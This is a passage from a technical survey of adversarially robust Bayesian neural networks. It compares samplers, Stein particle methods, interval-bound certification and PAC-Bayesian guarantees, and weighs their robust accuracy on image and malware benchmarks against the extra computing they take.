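$$p(w, \tilde D \mid D) = \exp\{-L(\tilde D; w)\}\, p(w)\, g(\tilde D, D),$$

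where $g$ does not depend on $w$. For fixed weights, the attacker's distribution would then be proportional to $\exp\{-L\}\,g$. The attacker's rule requires $\exp\{L - \kappa c\}$ instead, so $g$ would have to be proportional to $\exp\{2L - \kappa c\}$. That expression does depend on $w$, which is a contradiction. The learner's rule makes low-loss pairs of weights and data probable, while the attacker's makes high-loss pairs probable.

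The earlier one-weight model shows the conflict. The weight is 1 or −1, and the attacked input is −0.5 or +0.5. For each weight, one input gives a loss of 2.25 and the other gives 0.25. The current pair of weight and input has the high loss with probability 0.88 after the attacker moves, but with probability 0.12 after the learner moves. In a valid Gibbs sampler, the long-run distribution of the pair would be the same after either move.

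The weights in this example still settle into a stable pattern, with each value occurring half the time. The proof therefore does not imply that the algorithm diverges or that its networks are weak, and Arce and colleagues state that their criticism is formal and that they are not judging the algorithm's empirical usefulness. However, the algorithm's samples do not represent any posterior, so the spread of its weights has no Bayesian interpretation, and nobody can check its accuracy by comparing it with a better sampler. One NeurIPS reviewer had already asked in 2018 which joint posterior the method was sampling.

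By contrast, *Post-train Black-box Defense via Bayesian Boundary Correction* (2023) starts from a joint probability for the clean data, the adversarial examples and the classifier, and training maximises this probability. It saves computation by adding the defence to an already trained network, which it leaves intact.

### Stein variational gradient descent

A sampler produces its weight settings one after another. Stein variational gradient descent, which Liu and Wang introduced in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2016), moves $P$ particles at the same time:

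$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \frac{\eta}{P} \sum_{j=1}^{P} \Big[ k(w_j, w_i)\, \nabla_{w_j} \log p(w_j \mid D) + \nabla_{w_j} k(w_j, w_i) \Big].$$

The kernel $k(w, w') = \exp(-\|w - w'\|^2 / 2h^2)$ measures how close two particles are. The first term in the brackets moves each particle towards probable weights, using its neighbours' gradients as well as its own. The second term equals $k(w_j, w_i)\,(w_i - w_j)/h^2$, which pushes particle $i$ away from particle $j$.

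For example, suppose the posterior is a standard Gaussian over one weight, with $h = 1$ and particles at 0 and 1. The particle at 0 is at the peak, but the other particle's gradient and the repulsion both push it left. The particle at 1 also moves left, but more slowly than it would alone. They stop at about −0.74 and +0.74. Without the repulsion, both would end at 0. With only one particle, there is no repulsion, so the method reduces to ordinary gradient ascent towards the most probable weights.

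### Mode collapse and the information-gain term

If all ten particles end at nearly the same weights, which is called mode collapse, they take ten times the computation of a point network and make the same predictions. Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, argue that mode collapse limits Adv-BNN, whose draws all come from near one peak of the posterior. An adversarial example exploits patterns that a set of weights has learned, so draws that share those patterns share the weakness.

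A single region of the posterior can be more varied than this suggests. In the HMC runs of Izmailov and colleagues, for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, one chain captured almost as much variety as several chains, although a chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated modes. A narrow Gaussian's shape and width may therefore be a bigger problem than its covering only one mode.

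Doan and colleagues train ten particles with the Stein update on adversarial examples. At each of ten PGD steps, they average the gradient over all the particles, so this is a shared-input attack. Their update multiplies the repulsion by $\gamma/P = 0.001$ relative to the loss gradient. If their loss is the usual minibatch average, the exact Stein update would use one divided by the number of training images, or 0.00002 for CIFAR-10. Their repulsion would then be 50 times too strong for the Bayesian target, as though the data contained 1,000 images instead of 50,000. On STL-10, which has 5,000 training images, it would be five times too strong. The update also has no explicit prior term.

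They add a penalty on changes in information gain, defined as

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = \mathcal{H}\big[\mathbb{E}_w\, p(y \mid x, w)\big] - \mathbb{E}_w\, \mathcal{H}\big[p(y \mid x, w)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy. This is the disagreement between draws that came to 0.71 bits for the odd scrawl. The training loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[L(w, x_{\text{adv}}, y)\big] + \lambda\, \big|\mathrm{IG}(x) - \mathrm{IG}(x_{\text{adv}})\big|,$$

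with $\lambda = 5$ on CIFAR-10 and 20 on STL-10. Suppose the particles agree on a clean image but disagree on its attacked version by 0.71 bits, or 0.49 in natural units. The penalty is about 2.5 on CIFAR-10 and 9.9 on STL-10, while random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3.

If the particles collapse together, both information gains become zero and the penalty vanishes, so it has to be used together with repulsion between the particles. The penalty also works against one reason for using a BNN, which is to detect attacks by measuring disagreement. Such a detector needs attacked images to produce more disagreement than clean ones, and training with the penalty brings the two levels closer together.

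Pham, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models*, use a separate loss term to encourage diversity in large pretrained models. They train only small low-rank additions to the weights, so they don't need to store several complete models. Their method guards against changes to the weights, not the inputs, so their work provides no evidence about robustness to attacks.

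### The bound on risk

The word "provably" in the title of Doan and colleagues' paper refers to a bound on the gap between the error rates on clean and attacked inputs. Its valid core takes two steps. The gap cannot exceed the probability that a label drawn from the clean prediction differs from one drawn from the attacked prediction. By Jensen's inequality, that probability is at most

$$1 - \exp\Big(\sum_c p(c \mid x, w) \log p(c \mid x_{\text{adv}}, w)\Big),$$

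and averaging over weights and data gives the bound. It can be loose. If a network gives two labels a probability of 0.5 each and the attack changes nothing, the bound is 0.5 although the gap is zero.

The main text then subtracts $\lambda$ times the difference in information gain inside the exponential. This can only raise the bound, so the theorem holds but doesn't justify including the penalty. The appendix derives a smaller bound by replacing the sum with a negative Kullback–Leibler divergence. This step appears to be a mistake, because it replaces an upper bound with a smaller quantity. If identical particles give the true label a probability of 0.5 on the clean input and 0.6 on the altered one, the error rates differ by 0.1, but the appendix's formula allows a difference of only 0.02. Only the experiments therefore support the information-gain term. Even the valid bound applies only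 to the adversarial examples that the attack found, not to the worst ones that exist.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and STL-10

Doan and colleagues used the same networks and training radius that Liu and colleagues had used for Adv-BNN. They attacked the BNNs with 20 steps of PGD, averaged over ten draws or particles. They ablated the information-gain term only on STL-10.

| Network | Clean | Radius 0.015 | Radius 0.035 | Radius 0.07 |
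|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, point network, adversarially trained | 80.3% | 58.3% | 31.1% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Adv-BNN | 79.7% | 64.2% | 37.7% | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-10, particles with information gain | 83.6% | 75.5% | 50.2% | 16.9% |
| STL-10, point network, adversarially trained | 63.2% | 46.7% | 27.4% | 7.0% |
| STL-10, Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 47.9% | 31.4% | 9.1% |
| STL-10, particles only | 63.6% | 54.2% | 36.6% | 19.4% |
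| STL-10, particles with information gain | 64.3% | 60.0% | 48.2% | 27.3% |

The table extends Zimmermann's retest to CIFAR-10, where averaging lowered Adv-BNN's accuracy from 45.4% to 37.7% at a radius of 0.035 and halved its original lead over the point network.

The figures for the point networks match those Liu and colleagues had published, but better-tuned networks exist. On STL-10, Zimmermann's retuned network reached 30.6% at a radius of 0.035, still well below the particle method's 48.2%. On CIFAR-10, Jin and colleagues' VGG16 kept 49.2% accuracy under 20-step PGD at a radius of 0.031. Interpolation gives about 55% for the particle method at that radius, so its lead shrinks from 19 points to roughly six.

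Most of the improvement on STL-10 came from the information-gain term. At 0.035, replacing the mean-field posterior with particles added 5.2 points, and including this term added another 11.6. The term doesn't require a Bayesian posterior, so a trainer could apply it to any group of networks that learn together.

The method also needs about 11 times as much computation as the point network. Ten particles usually take 110 passes per update, and the clean images in the information-gain term add ten more. Doan and colleagues report neither running times nor hardware. Adversarially training ten separate point networks and averaging their predictions would take slightly less computation, but the experiments did not include such an ensemble.

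The test gradient contains no sampling noise because the network predicts with the same ten particles that the attack averages over. Accuracy levelled off after 20 of 100 attack steps. However, the attack averaged the gradients of the separate losses instead of targeting the averaged prediction, which could matter a lot. Adversarial examples made for one particle at a radius of 0.015 reduced that particle's accuracy to 0%, while the other particles still classified most of them correctly. If the 0% covers all the test images and not only successful attacks, each particle alone is far weaker than an adversarially trained point network, and the robustness comes entirely from the particles' disagreement. Averaging the loss gradients is a poor test of such a network because the attack keeps trying to raise the loss of particles it has already fooled.

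Two further tests are weak evidence of robustness. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 78.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.035. Because it is weaker than PGD, Doan and colleagues infer that the gradients are informative, but a stronger gradient attack may still exist. They also report over 83% accuracy under $L_2$ attacks with the same numerical radii. However, an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.035 allows changes with an $L_2$ norm about 55 times larger than an $L_2$ radius of 0.035 does, so almost any network would pass the $L_2$ test.

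### Attacking malware features instead of program files

Particle methods take less compute on small networks. In *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness*, Doan, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied the Stein method, without the information-gain term, to detecting malicious Windows programs. An attacker who edits a program must keep it working, and gradients cannot be propagated from the detector back to the file. Building valid adversarial programs during training would therefore be very slow.

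The detector sees only a list of 2,381 numerical features computed from the file, so the researchers run PGD directly on those features. This avoids recomputing them at every attack step, which would take about 160 milliseconds per file, or 37 days per step for 20 million files on one processor. The shortcut is safe if the allowed feature changes include everything that a real edit can produce. Many of the altered feature lists correspond to no working program, so the network also trains against attacks that could never occur.

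The comparison includes an adversarially trained point network based on the same architecture:

| Dataset and network | No attack | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOREL-20M, point network | 95.4% | 89.9% | 47.7% | 13.3% |
| SOREL-20M, particles | 95.5% | 90.5% | 62.9% | 23.1% |
| EMBER, point network | 86.9% | 79.5% | 64.0% | 42.8% |
| EMBER, particles | 89.2% | 84.8% | 78.0% | 52.6% |

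On SOREL-20M, the larger dataset, the particles gained less than a point at the smaller radius and 15 points at a radius of 0.1. The attack again averaged gradients over the particles. More particles gave more robustness, but this comparison also lacks an ensemble of separately trained point networks.

The researchers also tested real altered programs. One set contained 7,137 viruses padded with 100,000 meaningless bytes, and the other contained 1,001 files from a stronger published attack. The particle network detected 99.9% of the files in each set, while the adversarially trained point network detected 92.6% and 91.8%, respectively. The files were not tailored to either detector, so these figures measure resistance to existing attacks, not to an attacker who knows the particles.

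### Whether sampling has become affordable

Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling now takes roughly as long as optimisation, and they summarise recent experiments in support. These include a ResNet-18, where sampling reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 90% for an ensemble, and a language model in which the sampler covered 218 million of 8 billion weights. The experiments measure accuracy, likelihood, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, but none of the comparisons involves adversarial training or an attack.

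If the claim carried over, one chain would take much less computation than ten particles. Adversarial training of the starting network in the worked example takes 430,100 passes, and a sampling phase of equal length would bring the total to 860,200, a fifth of what ten particles need. But Sommer and Rügamer also recommend running several chains in parallel, and ten chains would take twice as much computation as ten particles.

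They consider the accept-or-reject step unhelpful for large networks because it rejects most proposals, and they expect a poor starting point or too few samples to cause larger errors than omitting the step. Dropping it would also remove the comparison that a noisy attack makes unreliable. But the gradients would still favour weights that the attack fails to break, and the evidence on ordinary posteriors doesn't show how large the resulting error would be.

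Sommer and Rügamer estimate that a sampled network can still need up to 1,000 times as much computation per prediction as an ordinary one, and they call for research on compressing the samples into fewer. Robustness tests would also need more computation. Forty steps of PGD averaged over 1,000 samples take 40,000 gradients per image, 100 times as many as Feng and colleagues used.

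## Training with bounds instead of attacks

PGD can miss the worst input and so underestimate the worst-case loss, which means that training on the inputs it finds gives no guarantee against a stronger attack. Another approach is to compute an upper bound on the loss over all allowed inputs and train the network to keep that bound low. Because the bound overestimates the worst-case loss, no attack within the radius can succeed if the network would still choose the right label at the bound, and the image then counts as certified.

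Finding the exact worst case is NP-complete even for a point network. The exact method *MIPVerify*, which *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) builds on, takes time exponential in the number of unstable ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input is negative, and it is unstable if an attack within the radius can change that input's sign. Training needs a bound at every update, so it uses looser bounds that take much less computation.

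### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each input value with a range and works out the range of every neuron, one layer at a time. Take a neuron with weights (2, −1) and inputs (0.5, 0.5), each of which the attacker may change by 0.1. The clean output is 0.5. The attacker can shift it by at most $2 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.1 = 0.3$, so the output lies between 0.2 and 0.8. For a layer with weight matrix $W$ and biases $b$, the centres $c$ and half-widths $r$ of the ranges become

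$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The algorithm then applies the activation function to both ends of each range.

These ranges are exact for the first layer but usually too wide for later layers. Suppose a second neuron has weights (1, 1), so its range is 0.8 to 1.2, and the next layer subtracts this neuron from the first. IBP subtracts opposite ends of the two ranges, which gives −1.0 to 0. But the result equals $x_1 - 2x_2$, which lies between −0.8 and −0.2. To reach 0, $x_1$ would have to be 0.6 in the first neuron and 0.4 in the second.

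The excess grows with width and depth. A layer with 512 inputs and weights of average size 0.05 makes the ranges about 26 times wider, and two such layers make them about 650 times wider. Linear bound propagation (LBP) bounds each neuron by linear functions of its inputs, which keeps some of the dependence between neurons. Its bounds are tighter but take more computation.

To bound a classifier's loss, IBP takes the lower bound on the true label's score and the upper bounds on all the other scores. Applying softmax to these values gives a lower bound on the true label's probability.

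### The robust likelihood

Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, brought this bound into BNN training. Their robust likelihood mixes the clean probability of the true label with its worst-case probability:

$$\lambda\, p(y \mid x, w) + (1-\lambda) \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} p(y \mid x+\delta, w).$$

They set $\lambda = 0.25$ and replaced the minimum with the IBP bound. If the clean probability is 0.9 and the bound is 0.3, the mixture is 0.45 and the loss is 0.80. If the bound falls to zero, the mixture is still 0.225, so an image that cannot be certified adds only 1.49 to the loss.

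Each update draws one set of weights, computes the clean prediction, propagates the input ranges through the same weights and differentiates the combined loss. Because the weights are fixed within an update, interval bound propagation needs no modification for a Bayesian neural network. The worst case is computed separately for each draw of the weights. Wicker and colleagues describe the mixture of clean and worst-case likelihoods as a well-defined probability, but its values over the labels need not sum to one, so training again targets a generalised posterior.

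Only the likelihood changes, so the method works with any approximate inference method. The researchers tried five:

- Bayes by Backprop
- NoisyAdam and VOGN, two variational methods that adapt their steps to the curvature of the loss
- SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that ordinary gradient descent visits
- HMC

A bound suits HMC better than an attack. IBP always returns the same value for the same weights, so it adds no noise to the accept-or-reject step. Its error also biases sampling towards weights that are easy to certify, rather than weights that PGD fails to break. However, the HMC run was short, with only 25 samples and 25 leapfrog steps per sample, on a network of about 407,000 weights.

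### Certified and attacked accuracy

Wicker and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. They certified each image by running interval bound propagation (IBP) on every sampled set of weights and averaging the bounds. With networks trained on bounds, they certified up to 75% of test images on MNIST and 73% on FashionMNIST, both at an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.1, and up to 50% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1/255.

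On MNIST, networks trained on ten-step PGD and networks trained on bounds both kept about 80% accuracy under PGD. The PGD-trained networks had a certified accuracy of zero because IBP was too loose to prove anything about them. This does not mean that a successful attack exists. On FashionMNIST, however, PGD training raised the accuracy that LBP could certify. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 60%, so the best network's accuracy under attack must have been between roughly 50% and 60%.

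The MNIST figure for the BNNs is lower than an earlier one for a point network. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used exact verification on an MNIST classifier at the same radius. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of images and certified the other 95.6%. Exact verification explains only part of the gap. It could have certified at most about 80% of images for the BNNs, because PGD had already found errors on the rest. The networks were not matched, and Wicker and colleagues did not train a point network on the same bounds.

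Their certificate also does not capture the main advantage a BNN might have, which is that the errors of different weight draws can cancel when their predictions are averaged. In the earlier one-weight example, the averaged prediction is always 0, but IBP gives each of the two draws a range of −0.5 to 0.5, so the averaged range is also −0.5 to 0.5. The certificate applies only to one fixed set of draws, so a network that draws new weights for every prediction needs an extra statistical margin.

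Training on bounds raised the entropy of MNIST networks' predictions on clothing images, which were not in the training data. The researchers' formula averages the entropies of the separate draws and leaves out the disagreement between them, so a point network trained on bounds might show the same apparent improvement in uncertainty.

### Passes per update

IBP multiplies by two matrices per layer, $W$ and $|W|$, so it takes about twice as much arithmetic as an ordinary prediction. The clean prediction brings the total to about 3 passes per update. The same loss with a $K$-step attack takes $K + 2$ passes, or 12 with ten steps. If an attack step counts as half a pass, the ten-step total falls to 7.

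The saving matters more when a trainer averages the weight update over several draws. Ten draws take 30 passes with IBP and 120 with a separate ten-step attack on each draw. IBP removes the attack steps, but its computation still grows in proportion to the number of draws. Wicker and colleagues also tried training on ten randomly sampled radii per batch. This would take about 20 passes per update, and it made the certified results worse.

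### What training on bounds gives up

The CIFAR-10 certificate covers changes of one brightness step per pixel, an eighth of the usual radius of 8/255. Training at a larger radius does not necessarily extend the certificate. On MNIST, the best training radius was slightly larger than the one used in testing. A smaller training radius weakened the certificates, and a much larger one harmed learning in the variational methods.

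Training with bounds also loses some accuracy. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60%, compared with 93–95% for the ResNet-18 networks of Feng and colleagues, which had no adversarial training. Much of this difference comes from the network's small size, but a deeper network would have looser bounds. To keep the ranges narrow, training has to shrink the weights or make them sparse, which limits what the network can represent. Putting less emphasis on the bound reduces certified accuracy, which was about 50 points lower at $\lambda = 0.75$ than at 0.25 with Bayes by Backprop on MNIST.

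According to *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025), methods that combine attacks with bounds currently give point networks the best results on both robustness and clean accuracy. There appears to be no published version of these methods for BNNs.

### Probabilistic robustness and decision robustness

In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2025) distinguish two properties of a trained BNN. Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability that a weight draw is safe on every allowed input. Decision robustness holds if the averaged prediction is safe on every allowed input.

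Probabilistic robustness and decision robustness do not imply each other. Suppose that 60% of posterior draws always give the true label a probability of at least 0.55, but one input reduces it to 0.05 for the other 40%. Probabilistic robustness is 0.6, but the average at that input may be only 0.35, so the decision can fail. Now suppose that each of ten draws fails on a different input, giving the true label a probability of 0.1 there and 0.9 elsewhere. Probabilistic robustness is zero because every draw fails somewhere, but the decision is robust because the average never falls below 0.82. A BNN whose robustness comes from disagreement between draws would resemble the second case.

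### Bounds over boxes of weights

Both properties involve infinitely many weight settings, so Wicker and colleagues work with boxes that cover part of the weight space. They build each box by drawing weights from the posterior and letting each weight vary by a small margin, then propagate the ranges of the weights and inputs through the network together. In the neuron above, letting each weight vary by 0.1 widens the output range from 0.2–0.8 to 0.1–0.9. If every output in the final range is safe, the whole box is safe, and its posterior probability counts towards a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. Boxes in which every network fails give an upper bound in the same way.

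For decision robustness, the lower bound is a sum over the boxes, where each box contributes its posterior probability times the lowest probability that any weights in the box give to the true label. The uncovered part of the posterior contributes zero. If the boxes cover 90% of the posterior and each guarantees the true label a probability of at least 0.7, the averaged probability is at least 0.63. HMC represents the posterior as a finite set of samples, so the boxes have no width and each propagation covers only one sample.

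Large networks are difficult because a box has to cover the likely range of nearly every weight at once. A box extending three standard deviations either side of the mean contains 99.7% of one weight's values, but less than 8% of the posterior for 1,000 independent weights. Covering half the posterior of ResNet-18's 11 million weights takes about 5.4 standard deviations. Every network in that box would have to be safe, including those whose weights all take their worst values together.

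Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, let each box grow until the safety check fails, and extend it further in directions that the gradient suggests are harmless. They compared this with fixed boxes, allowing the same number of propagations per image and correcting an error in the earlier code. The average lower bounds on probabilistic robustness for MNIST include:

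| Hidden layers | Radius | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 128 neurons | 0.025 | 26.0% | 58.4% |
| One of 512 neurons | 0.025 | 10.0% | 37.3% |
| Two of 50 neurons | 0.01 | 58.6% | 71.8% |
| Two of 256 neurons | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% |
| Two of 1,024 neurons | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Except for the network with two layers of 50 neurons, these networks have weights with standard deviations of around 0.00001, which makes them almost deterministic. On CIFAR-10, Batten and colleagues certified 35.6%, but at a radius of zero, so that figure accounts for the randomness of the weights but not for any attack.

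Training on bounds makes verification much easier. In tests by Wicker and colleagues, MNIST networks with ordinary training had low bounds even at a radius of 0.001, while networks trained with the robust likelihood had useful bounds at 0.1. At 0.03, the bounds for the robustly trained networks began to fall only when the networks were wide and had three layers. On chest X-rays, the method gave useful guarantees for images of 128 by 128 pixels but none at 224 by 224. The method can also certify uncertainty by proving that no allowed change to an image unlike the training data makes the network confident about it.

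### Averaging one layer at a time

*BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) bounds the averaged prediction without dividing the weight space. The method works backwards from the last layer, averaging over each layer's weights before bounding the result over that layer's inputs. It finds the exact answer in the one-weight example, which IBP on separate draws does not. It also covers the whole Gaussian posterior. An earlier method cut off each weight's distribution at three standard deviations, which kept only 0.1% of the posterior for a network with two layers of 48 neurons.

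The computation grows polynomially with depth and width, although an optional refinement step grows exponentially with width. Adams and colleagues certified an average radius of 0.015 for an MNIST network with one layer of 64 neurons and 0.0032 for one with three such layers. For small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the small certified radius was a bigger obstacle than speed. The computation took 1.8 seconds on average, but the radius was about 0.0001, roughly a fortieth of one brightness step.

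Recent progress on probabilistic verification does not necessarily carry over to BNNs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), for example, deals with random inputs and fixed weights.

### Guarantees for unseen data

All these certificates concern particular images. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024) bound the expected error under attack on new images, using only training data. They do this for deep networks by combining PAC-Bayesian theory with randomised smoothing. Sabanayagam and colleagues had a similar aim for linear regression.

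Smoothing replaces each weight draw's prediction with the label that draw gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. If that label appears with probability $p > 1/2$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, no change to the input smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ in $L_2$ norm can alter the smoothed prediction, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This bound is the certified radius, which is 0.64 when $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$.

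Let $\hat R$ be the share of training images, averaged over weight draws, that the smoothed network gets wrong or cannot certify at the chosen radius. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the expected error under attack is no higher than the largest $R$ that satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat R \,\|\, R) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \log(2\sqrt{n}/\beta)}{n}.$$

The divergence on the left-hand side compares two coin tosses with probabilities $\hat R$ and $R$. If $\hat R$ is 40% and the right-hand side is 0.01, the bound on $R$ is about 47%. Sampling the noise and the weights adds small corrections.

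Mustafa and colleagues obtained bounds below 100% on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, where the network had 41 million weights. On CIFAR-10, they used 70% of the training data to learn the centre of the prior and the rest to train the posterior and compute the bound. Without the learned prior, the posterior did no better than guessing.

Obtaining this guarantee still involves attacks during training, and it takes a lot of computing. Training used ten-step PGD with four noise samples per step, or about 44 passes per update. Certification used 300 weight draws and 10,100 noise samples per draw, or about 3 million predictions per image. Training and certification on CIFAR-10 took about 30 hours on eight A100s.

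The robustness does not seem to come from the random weights. For a linear classifier with at least six inputs, Mustafa and colleagues prove that adding independent Gaussian noise to the weights raises the lower bound on the average loss under attack above the loss of the central weights alone. The noise makes the weight vector longer on average, and an $L_2$ attack shifts the score in proportion to that length. For a central vector of 784 weights and length 1, noise with standard deviation 0.05 on each weight increases the average length to about 1.7. They introduced input smoothing partly to offset this effect.

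## What robustness the extra computing buys

Adversarially trained BNNs take from 2 to 120 passes per update. For the more demanding methods, a fair comparison is a point network given the same amount of computation. The table lists each method's accuracy under the strongest reported attack. Radii are $L_\infty$ unless marked otherwise.

| Approximate posterior | Attack in training | Passes per update | Dataset and radius | Robust accuracy | Test attack |
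|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (retuned point network) | PGD | about 11 | STL-10, 0.035 | 30.6% | PGD |
| Mean-field Gaussian (Adv-BNN) | One-draw PGD | 11 | STL-10, 0.035 | 30.3% | Averaged PGD, 150 steps |
| Mean-field Gaussian | Averaged PGD | 101 with ten draws | STL-10, 0.035 | 31.2% | Averaged PGD, 150 steps |
| Ten particles | PGD on all particles | 110 | STL-10, 0.035 | 36.6% | Averaged PGD, 20 steps |
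| Ten particles, information gain | PGD on all particles | 120 | STL-10, 0.035 | 48.2% | Averaged PGD, 20 steps |
| None (VGG16 point network) | PGD | about 11 | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 49.2% | PGD, 20 steps |
| Mean-field Gaussian (Adv-BNN) | One-draw PGD | 11 | CIFAR-10, 0.035 | 37.7% | Averaged PGD, 20 steps |
| Ten particles, information gain | PGD on all particles | 120 | CIFAR-10, 0.035 | 50.2% | Averaged PGD, 20 steps |
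| Mean-field Gaussian | Random mixture of one-step attacks | up to 2 | MNIST, $L_2$ radius 2 | 70% | PGD, 50 steps |
| Gaussian or HMC samples | Interval bounds | 3 | MNIST, 0.1 | up to 75% | Certificate |

The STL-10 rows are the easiest to compare because they use the same perturbation radius and because two separate tests of Adv-BNN with averaged PGD gave similar results, 30.3% for Zimmermann and 31.4% for Doan and colleagues. Both mean-field BNNs are within one percentage point of the retuned point-estimate network, and only the particle methods are clearly ahead of it.

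The CIFAR-10 rows use two different radii. Liu and colleagues' point network lost 27 points of accuracy between radii of 0.015 and 0.035, so a difference of 0.004 corresponds to about five points. The two MNIST rows differ in norm and in what they measure. The 70% is an upper estimate, since a stronger attack could lower it. A tighter bound could raise the 75%, which is a guaranteed minimum.

The table leaves out training with MEAN, which Däubener and colleagues compared only with other ways of training BNNs, and the particle-based malware detector, whose radii apply to file features instead of pixels.

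### Where adversarially trained point networks stand

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In late 2020, its CIFAR-10 table for a radius of 8/255 listed Mądry and colleagues' method at 44.0% and the best network at 65.9%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 networks for the same test, the best of which reaches 75.3%. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) explains that the leaderboard excludes defences that rely on randomness at prediction time because attacks designed for them often succeed. A BNN that draws new weights for every prediction is therefore excluded, and no common ranking covers both such BNNs and deterministic networks.

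The best point networks train on synthetic images from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Accuracy has risen with data and computation, as shown by results from Huang and colleagues and the 2024 record. WRN means Wide ResNet and is followed by the network's depth and width, while ViT means vision transformer. An epoch here is 50,000 images, real or synthetic.

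| Network | Synthetic images | Epochs | Training operations | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | none | 200 | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 800 | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 2 × 10²⁰ | 93.3% | 70.7% |
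| ViT-B/2, aligned with a diffusion model | 50 million | 2,000 | – | 95.1% | 72.0% |
| WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 10,000 | over 10²¹ | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The operation counts for the first five rows are estimates from a formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. In this formula, training with a ten-step attack takes about $7822\,ND$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images processed, counting repeats.

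The last row is their own network. The current leader adds *MeanSparse* (2024) to a network of the same design. MeanSparse inserts an operation before each activation function in an adversarially trained network. The operation blocks small variations around a channel's average value, so many small changes to the input have no effect on later layers. The leader's robust accuracy is 1.6 points higher than the 2024 record, and its clean accuracy is almost the same.

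Progress since 2024 has been slow. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review from October 2026, still describes the 74% network as the state of the art. The scaling study had predicted this slowdown. Bartoldson and colleagues modelled the loss as

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the synthetic images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. With good synthetic images, the best use of a larger budget is to increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate, so nine times the computation pays for a network three times as large and three times as much data.

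The fitted law levels off at about 90% accuracy, and approaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations. Part of the remaining error comes from attacked images that do not clearly show the labelled object. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the record network had misclassified, and could not reliably recognise the labelled object in 727 of them. Without those 727 images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5%.

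### The same computing spent on a point network

A straight line fitted to published CIFAR-10 results gives a rough exchange rate between computation and robustness. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, found that for adversarially trained point networks

$$\text{accuracy under AutoAttack} \approx 4.21 \log_{10} C - 14.98,$$

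where $C$ is the number of training operations and accuracy is in per cent. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore adds about 4.2 points. For the WRN-70-16 in the table, the line gives 70.6%, and the measured figure is 70.7%. The line is reliable only within the range of existing networks. It would reach 90% at about $10^{25}$ operations, far earlier than the scaling law predicts, because it has no plateau.

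A BNN with ten draws per attack step takes about nine times as much computation to train as a point network of the same size, and one with ten particles and the information-gain term takes about 11 times as much. At the rate above, using that much computation to train a point network would raise its robust accuracy by about four points. A BNN's robust accuracy therefore has to be more than four points higher than that of a point network of equal size to justify the extra computation.

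The mean-field BNN trained on averaged PGD did not achieve that, with leads of 0.6 and 2.6 points on STL-10. The particle method may have, since its lead over a well-tuned VGG16 on CIFAR-10 was about six points after adjusting for the radius. But the attack in that test used the average of the particles' gradients instead of targeting their averaged prediction, so a stronger attack might reduce the lead.

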